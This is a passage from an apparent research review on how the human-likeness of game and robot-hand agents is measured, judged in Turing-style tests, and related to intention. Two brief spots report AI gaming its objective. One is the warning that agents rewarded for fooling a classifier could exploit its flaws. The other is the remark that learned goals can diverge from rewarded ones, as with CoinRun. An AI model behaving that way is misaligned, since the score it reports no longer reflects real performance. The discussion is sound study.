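Neither measure is enough by itself. Time warping doesn't register an unnaturally long pause, and the Wasserstein distance doesn't distinguish walking to a door from walking away from it. The agent that jerks back gets almost the same Wasserstein distance as the one that pauses, though jerking back would probably look much stranger.

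Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization*, used both measures on a simulated robot hand that had to do things like open a door. They applied each measure to the states that the hand passed through and to its actions, then rescaled the results:

Score = 1 − (agent's distance − human distance) / (random agent's distance − human distance)

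The agent's distance is how far its trajectories are from people's, and the human distance is how far people's trajectories are from each other's. A score of 1 means the agent is as close to people as they are to one another, and 0 means it is no closer than an agent that acts at random.

One standard agent opened the door in 96% of attempts but scored −0.06 for time warping on states, slightly worse than random. It pressed the handle with the back of its hand and pulled without gripping it. An agent can therefore have a high success rate and still move very unnaturally. Guo and colleagues also built agents from segments of human movement. These agents scored much higher and more often convinced human judges.

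Averaging over people can also give the same result for a route that half of them take and a route that nobody takes. Suppose half of all players pass a fountain one metre to the left of its centre, and the other half pass one metre to the right. An agent that always goes left is 0 metres from half the players' paths and 2 metres from the rest, so it is 1 metre away on average. An agent that goes through the middle is 1 metre from everyone, so it also averages 1 metre. The Wasserstein distance between the agent's positions and the players' is the same in both cases too.

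### Playing style

Averages hide an individual player's habits. In *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence*, Lin (2025) proposes measuring these habits by sorting a game's situations into a limited number of types and comparing what players do in each.

In chess, style is hard to separate from strength, since stronger players choose different moves. Carlson starts from Maia-3's predictions for a player's rating and adds 32 numbers that describe the individual. Among players above 3000, these numbers improved accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. Carlson also cites earlier work that gained 4 to 5 points by retraining Maia for individual players, but this required at least 5,000 games from each. The position and the player's rating seem to account for most of what a program can predict about the player's next move.

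An agent's style of play can come from chance. When van Ham trained agents for a small strategy game several times by the same method, some turned out more aggressive than others. Lin treats style as a reflection of an agent's beliefs, values and intentions, which may be true of people but need not be true of trained agents.

Van Ham described each player's style with three numbers, for aggressiveness, management and exploration. Two kinds of agent, both trained without human games, were much closer to the human range (distances of 0.6 and 0.9) than a bot that followed fixed rules (3.0). Yet people who played against the trained agents did not rate them as more human-like than the bot. Ratings depended more on how intelligent and fair an opponent seemed.

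So an agent can play in a human style without seeming human. This result is tentative, because only 27 people finished the experiment and each of them faced just one kind of opponent. Three broad numbers may also leave out whatever the players noticed. (Van Ham calls an opponent "believable" if players perceive it as human-like, which is not the same as being a believable character.)

### What a high score can miss

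People may judge an opponent by one odd moment. In Tactical Troops, a game Świechowski helped develop AI for, a player wins by eliminating all the enemy's units. Świechowski and Ślęzak saw a computer player with two units left against one enemy. One of its units blocked the other's line of fire, so the other shot through it, killing both it and the enemy and winning the game. They say people rarely do this. The shot would raise the program's win rate but barely change a measure of human-likeness averaged over every move.

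In tests with another shooting game, judges recognised a player as a bot when it picked up items without looking at them, got stuck on the scenery or kept repeating the same mistake. Perfect aim is another common sign of a bot. Designers can make a bot's aim worse, but Świechowski and Ślęzak warn that the bot is then often too weak to pass for a competent person.

They also trained a neural network to tell people from bots in Tactical Troops, using up to 250 successive states of each game. It identified 81% of the human players, and 87% of the players it labelled human were human. It scored 0.92 on a combined measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, while an earlier program that used 20 summary statistics per match had scored 0.58. This suggests that summaries miss much of the difference between people and bots, but the new network also had far more matches to learn from. Of those matches,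 96% were between two bots, so the network may partly have learned to recognise bot-only matches.

Świechowski and Ślęzak suggest that agents that aren't human-like are easier to detect in games where human-like agents are harder to build. In rock-paper-scissors, even random choices are a reasonable way to play, so there is almost nothing to detect. Similarly, in the corridor, the trained Q-learner takes the same four steps as any sensible person, so its moves match theirs perfectly and both distances are 0, although it only looks up numbers in a table.

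## How human judges decide, and what their verdict shows about intention

The corridor gives a judge almost no evidence, so researchers who want human verdicts use games that leave more room for people and programs to differ. *A Turing Test for Computer Game Bots* (Hingston, 2009) describes the best-known early contest, the BotPrize. It took place in Unreal Tournament 2004, a shooting game in which players hunt each other through a three-dimensional arena. A judge played with another person and a bot (a program that controls a character), and tried to tell which of the two was human. The other person was only trying to win, not to help the judge. The first contest, in 2008, offered A$7,000 for a bot that could pass as human, and nobody won the prize.

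By 2012, every player carried a "judging gun" for tagging opponents as human or bot. A player's humanness rating was the percentage of their tags that were "human", and a bot needed more than 50% to win the main prize. Two bots reached 52% that year, according to UT Austin News' *Artificially Intelligent Game Bots Pass the Turing Test on Turing’s Centenary* (2012), while the human players averaged 40%.

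These ratings rest on very few judgements. *BotPrize 2012 Champion*, by Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen, who built UT^2, reports 27 judgements of that bot and 23 of the other winner, MirrorBot. The percentages correspond to 14 out of 27 and 12 out of 23, so either bot would have fallen below 50% if one vote had gone the other way.

Gizmodo objected that human players should have scored 100%, and that the judges had therefore failed. The objection is largely right, although a perfect score was unrealistic for people tagging each other in the middle of a gunfight. The six bots in the final table averaged 34%, so the judges called people human only slightly more often than they called bots human. The two winning bots fitted the judges' idea of a human player better than the average human did, but this doesn't mean they played as people do.

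UT^2's designers produced its fighting style by an artificial version of natural selection, which favoured networks that dealt more damage, took less and hit fewer walls. A bot selected only for killing enemies would develop perfect aim, so they made its shots less accurate when it moved fast or fired from far away. They also noticed that people with a grudge will chase an enemy even when it does them no good, and gave the bot the same habit. When it got stuck, it could replay recorded movements of human players. Mihai Polceanu's MirrorBot relied on imitating other players, and the paper *MirrorBot* attributes its success to this approach.

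### The Navigation Turing Test

A shooting game involves so many skills at once that it is hard to tell what gave a bot away. In *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021) therefore had people judge only how a character gets to a target. The character starts on an island, jumps across to the main map of a modern video game, and goes to a target in one of 16 places. Sixty judges watched pairs of videos and from each pair chose the one they thought more likely to show a human player.

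Half of the judges compared people with a "symbolic" agent, which received only a few numbers, such as the direction and distance of the target. The other half compared people with a "hybrid" agent, which also received a coarse image showing how far away things were. On average, judges picked the human 77% of the time against the symbolic agent and 84% of the time against the hybrid one.

These figures suggest that the symbolic agent was slightly more human-like. But when judges saw the two agents side by side, they usually chose the hybrid as the more human-like. They chose it 78% of the time if they had also been comparing the hybrid with people, and 62% of the time if they had been comparing the symbolic agent with people. Devlin and colleagues suspect that the other videos in a session influenced the judges. If so, an agent has no fixed level of apparent human-likeness.

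Human judges are too slow and expensive to consult after every round of training, so Devlin and colleagues also trained six neural networks to replace them. The networks learned from recordings labelled by whether a person or an agent made them, not by how human they looked to anyone. The two best networks classified 85% of new recordings correctly. They also agreed well with the human judges on pairs containing a person and an agent, because the majority of judges got every such pair right.

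When both videos in a pair showed AI agents, the choices of all six networks matched people's poorly. Neither video came from a human, so a network had to predict which one people would find more human-like, and the networks hadn't been trained to do that. The two best networks also received only the character's position, not the camera movements that a judge sees, and they may have relied on differences that people don't notice. Devlin and colleagues advise against rewarding agents for fooling such a network, because an agent could learn to exploit the network's weaknesses without becoming more human-like.

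### Judges' reasons in the 2023 study

In *Navigates Like Me*, Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023) repeated both comparisons with judges recruited online and added a third agent designed to look more human. In videos of the older agents, they had seen them swing the camera wildly or turn suddenly, often run into walls, and sometimes move too slowly. To make the new agent, they gave the hybrid agent finer steering and a penalty for each of these three faults.

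Each judge watched six pairs of videos, with a person in one video and an agent in the other. For each pair, judges chose the video that "navigates more like a human would in the real world", explained their choice and rated how certain they were.

| Agent | Judges | Median accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic | 50 | 0.83 | 0.67 to 1.00 |
| Hybrid | 50 | 0.83 | 0.83 to 1.00 |
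| New | 92 | 0.50 | 0.50 to 0.50 |

An accuracy of 0.83 means five right answers out of six, and 0.50 means three. With the new agent, the middle half of the judges got between two and four right, as we would expect if every judge had tossed a coin. Milani and colleagues count an agent as passing if the confidence interval includes 0.5, so only the new agent passed.

They then sorted 395 of the written explanations by the kind of reason given. Smoothness of movement was the most common, making up about 40% of the reasons for calling a video human-like and about 49% of the reasons for calling one not human-like. The other leading reasons were response to the surroundings, such as keeping to a path or picking up useful items, and apparent goal-directedness, as when a character seemed to know where it was going. Judges usually described the character they took for human as smoother, more responsive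 and more purposeful than the other.

The judges gave about the same mix of reasons for the hybrid agent, which they could detect, as for the new one, which they couldn't. They seem to have brought a fixed idea of human movement to the task. Looking for the jerkier character works well only when the agent moves less smoothly than a person.

Judges also disagreed about what smoothness indicated. Those who got more than 80% of their answers right tended to mention it as a sign of a human player. The others more often associated it with a machine, perhaps because they expected an AI to move more perfectly than a person. Experience with video games made no measurable difference to accuracy. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy, since judges felt surer about the hybrid agent than about the symbolic one but had the same median accuracy on both.

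The judges disagreed partly because the question could be read in two ways. Milani and colleagues wanted to know which character moved as a person would in real life. One judge took it that way and objected that nobody could jump down so far without being badly hurt. Another thought a character that bumped into a wall was human, because players do this when they look away from the screen for a moment. A judge thinking of real-life movement could count the same bump against the character. In a sample of 53 explanations, 11 were clearly about how people play video games, only two were clearly about how people move in the real world, and 40 could have been about either.

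### Failing to see a difference

When judges can't tell two things apart, the things may be alike or the test may be too weak to detect a difference. Under the rule Milani and colleagues used, an agent passes more easily with fewer judges, because a smaller sample gives a wider interval, which is more likely to include 0.5. They partly addressed this by repeatedly drawing 50 of the 92 judges at random, and the new agent passed every time. Judges recruited in the same way had also detected the two older agents, so inattention is unlikely to explain the result.

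However, the interval of exactly 0.50 to 0.50 is less precise than it looks. A judge with six trials can only score in steps of one-sixth, so the median barely moves. If judges had been right 55% of the time, the median for 92 of them would still usually have been 0.50. A stricter rule would require the whole interval for the average accuracy to fall within a margin set in advance, such as 45% to 55%.

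All 92 judges also watched the same six pairs of videos. The result is good evidence that people couldn't reliably pick out the agent in those videos, but weaker evidence about how it would look on other journeys. Milani and colleagues matched the human recordings to the agents' targets, so the recordings differed between the three comparisons. The choice of recordings could explain some of the difference between the agents' results, though a fall from 0.83 to 0.50 seems too large for it to explain entirely.

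### Building movement out of human movement

Penalties work only for faults that a designer has noticed. Guo and colleagues instead make an agent act through short pieces of recorded human behaviour. Their method, macro action quantization, has four steps:

1. They cut recordings of people doing a task into short runs of consecutive actions, called macro actions. The best results came from runs of nine.
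2. A network learns to represent these runs with a small numbered set of entries, called a codebook. Each entry stands for a type of movement.
3. To act, the agent picks a number, and the network turns that entry and the current situation into a new run of actions.
4. The agent learns from reward which numbers to pick, using any standard learning method.

The agent therefore still learns to get reward, but it has to use movements like the ones people made. All four test tasks used the same simulated robot hand as the comparison of trajectories. One task was opening a door, as in that comparison, and the others were hammering a nail, turning a pen and moving a ball. The results are therefore weak evidence of how an agent would explore a level or fight an opponent.

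Nineteen people judged the agents in two tests. In the first, each pair of videos showed a person and an agent, and judges mistook the best agent for the human 39% of the time. An agent indistinguishable from a person would score 50%. In the second, judges chose the more human-like of two videos, which could come from any two of seven agents and the human recordings. The best agent won 71% of its pairs and the human recordings won 74%, which Guo and colleagues describe as comparable.

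The second result looks much better than the first because most of the agent's opponents were other agents, some of them very unnatural. If the agent also won 39% of its pairs against people in this test, it would have needed to win about 76% against the other six agents to average 71%.

The method's successor confirms how much the opponents matter. *Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization* (Luqman, Nizamani and colleagues, 2026) uses two codebooks, one for fine movements and a smaller one that groups them into coarser movements. The researchers ran both kinds of test with 22 judges, but left the agents without codebooks out of the ranking.

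| Videos | 2025: taken for human | 2025: ranking | 2026: taken for human | 2026: ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human recordings | – | 74% | – | 71% |
| Best agent with two codebooks | – | – | 43% | 54% |
| Best agent with one codebook | 39% | 71% | 37% | 48% |
| Same learning method, no codebook | 24% | 38% | 25% | – |

The agent with one codebook did about as well against people as before, but its ranking score fell from 71% to 48% because it now faced better opponents. The new agent is probably a modest improvement. Luqman and colleagues didn't run a formal significance test. They showed judges videos only from each agent's five best runs out of 25, scored for success and human-likeness, so the percentages describe how human these agents look at their best.

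Even the human recordings were an odd standard, because people made them by controlling the hand remotely, which adds some jerkiness. In one recording, the hand carrying the ball overshot its target and corrected itself twice, and a judge decided it wasn't human.

### Playing against the agents

People who judge an agent from a video can't see how it would respond to them. In *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (Hösch, Sestini and colleagues, 2026), 15 people played against three kinds of agent. Two teams of two fought over a small zone, and the first team to hold it for a total of eight seconds won. The first kind of agent used the language model Gemma 3 as a planner. About twice a second, the model received a short description of the game and gave each agent one of four tasks: go to the zone, fight, defend the zone or retreat to recover health. Separate networks, trained by reinforcement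 learning, carried out the tasks. The second kind chose among the same tasks using hand-written rules. The third kind used a single trained network per agent for everything.

Nine of the 15 players (60%) chose the team with the language model as most like competent human players, five chose the single-network team and one chose the team with fixed rules. If players had no real preference, a chi-squared test gives about a 4% probability of a split at least this uneven, though Hösch and colleagues give 2.7%. With so few players, a few different answers would have changed the result.

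The team with the language model was rated the most human-like of the three, but it averaged 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 5, and no team reached the neutral score of 3. The players knew they were facing AI, which may have lowered all the scores. This team was also the hardest to beat, winning 26% of its games against people, compared with 13% for the fixed rules and 1% for the single network. Some players may have been responding to its strength when they rated how human-like it was.

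Players who chose the language-model team as more human often mentioned variety. One said the opponents felt more human when they seemed to adapt to the player's behaviour. This fits the records of play, in which the language model switched between tasks less predictably than the fixed rules did. Other reasons contradicted each other. One player thought jumping about to dodge bullets made the team seem more human, while another said it made no sense and showed the team was AI. Going for health when injured made one team seem human, but players counted the same habit against the fixed-rule team because it always did so at the same point.

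The language model may not have reasoned about the players. Its instructions required it to reply with two numbers and no reasoning, and specified when to use each task. The separate networks controlled jumping. The model could still have done some planning internally, but the players' only evidence of this was the changes of task.

Watching and playing each have advantages. Hingston describes an earlier study in which judges watched recordings of a shooting game and correctly identified 16 of 18 human players but only 27 of 48 bots. The BotPrize judges, who had to play while they judged, did much worse at recognising people. The games and bots differed, so the comparison is rough, but divided attention probably played a part. Milani and colleagues cite work on an in-game test in which some players concentrated on winning and others on judging. People watching a video can pause and replay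 it. Świechowski and Ślęzak cite a finding that judges assess a bot more accurately when they watch it from outside than when they see the game from its first-person view.

Someone playing against an agent, though, can block its path, hide, or take the item it seems to want, and then see what it does. Such changes help to distinguish one goal from another. But none of these studies asked judges to try them systematically, so the judges' verdicts are mostly about how the agents played.

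### From "human-like" to "intends"

Hingston says that if a bot passed the test, he would not claim it was intelligent, because intelligence is only one possible way to imitate a person. Similarly, an agent that judges can't tell from a person may not intend to reach the target it moves towards, even though people who move smoothly towards a target usually do.

The 2023 study gives a good reason to doubt this step. Milani and colleagues trained all three agents to reach the same target, with the same reward of 1 for getting there, the same extra reward for getting closer and the same small penalty for each step. By the end of training, all three took about 60 steps, or 12 seconds. The successful agent differed from the hybrid one only in these ways:

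| Feature | Hybrid agent | Successful agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp camera turns | No penalty | Penalty above a set angle |
| Hitting a wall | No penalty | Penalty of 0.05 |
| Moving too little in a step | No penalty | Penalty of 0.01 |
| Possible turns to each side | 30, 45 and 90 degrees | 18, 36, 45, 54, 72 and 90 degrees |

The judges reached different verdicts on the two agents, although both agents apparently had the same goal. The shared goal is an inference from how the agents were built, since the study did not set out to test intention. If the inference is right, either both agents intended to reach the target or neither did, and we can't tell which from the judges' verdicts.

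To turn 15 degrees left, the hybrid agent had to turn 45 degrees left and then 30 degrees right, which a judge could mistake for indecision about where to go. A person using the same controls would have to zigzag in the same way, while still intending to reach the target.

The penalties may have given the successful agent new goals, such as avoiding walls, but these would be goals about how to travel and don't make it any more likely that the agent intends to arrive. A better objection is that nobody checked what the agents had learned to pursue, which can differ from what training rewarded, as it did for the CoinRun agents. Here the target could appear in any of 16 places, so the agents could not simply have learned to go to one spot. But the hybrid and the successful agent could have learned different goals that happened to lead to the same places, and only further tests could rule that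 out.

The robot hand shows the reverse, that effective behaviour can look inhuman. One of the standard agents drove in the nail in every attempt, yet by the time-warping measure its movements were no closer to people's than random movements were. Two agents with codebooks moved much more like people by the same measure but never drove in the nail. Judges of the door task complained that the standard agent's hand seemed to glitch through the handle and that it opened the door "rudely". They were right that a person wouldn't do it that way, but this agent almost always opened the door.

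Failure doesn't rule out intention, since people often fail at what they intend to do. But if looking human were a good measure of intention, the agents that never drove in the nail would be more likely to have intended to drive it in than the one that always did. Animals also raise a problem for the view that intention requires human-likeness. Few people would deny that a dog is trying to get at some chocolate just because it doesn't move like a person.

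Someone who treats human-likeness as evidence can accept all of this, because their view requires only that human-like behaviour be more probable if an agent has intentions than if it doesn't. We reason similarly about other people, whose behaviour resembles ours and probably has similar causes. Suppose we start with even odds that an agent has intentions, and think that 80% of agents with intentions would pass as human but only 40% of those without. Seeing the agent pass then raises the probability that it has intentions from 50% to 67%.

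This is the best reply, but its strength depends on how the agent came to look human. If designers polish every agent until 80% of both kinds pass, a pass leaves the probability at 50%. Most of the agents in this section are of that sort. UT^2 chased enemies as if it had a grudge because its designers had seen people do so. When it replayed a person's recorded path, any intention behind the path was that person's, just as the jokes in Block's conversation machine were its programmers'. Guo and colleagues' agents are a mixed case, because people supplied the pieces of movement but the agents learned which ones to use.

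A resemblance to human play that nobody had aimed for would be better evidence of intention. Van Ham's strategy agents, trained without any human games, came close to human playing styles, but players didn't find them more human-like than a bot with fixed rules, so their impressions did not reflect that resemblance.

Some of the judges' reasons, such as smooth movement, also have little to do with whether an agent is trying to get somewhere. Changing course when the surroundings change is much more relevant. A defender of the argument could therefore set aside the overall verdict and keep the observations about responsiveness and purpose, which would support a claim of intention even if the agent looked nothing like a person.

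Milani and colleagues suggest that future judges could interrupt an agent on its way. In their game, a judge might move the target while the character was running towards it. If the jerky hybrid agent turned towards the new location and the smooth agent kept running to the old location, the judge would have better reason to think the hybrid agent was trying to reach the target, even though the smooth agent still looked more human.
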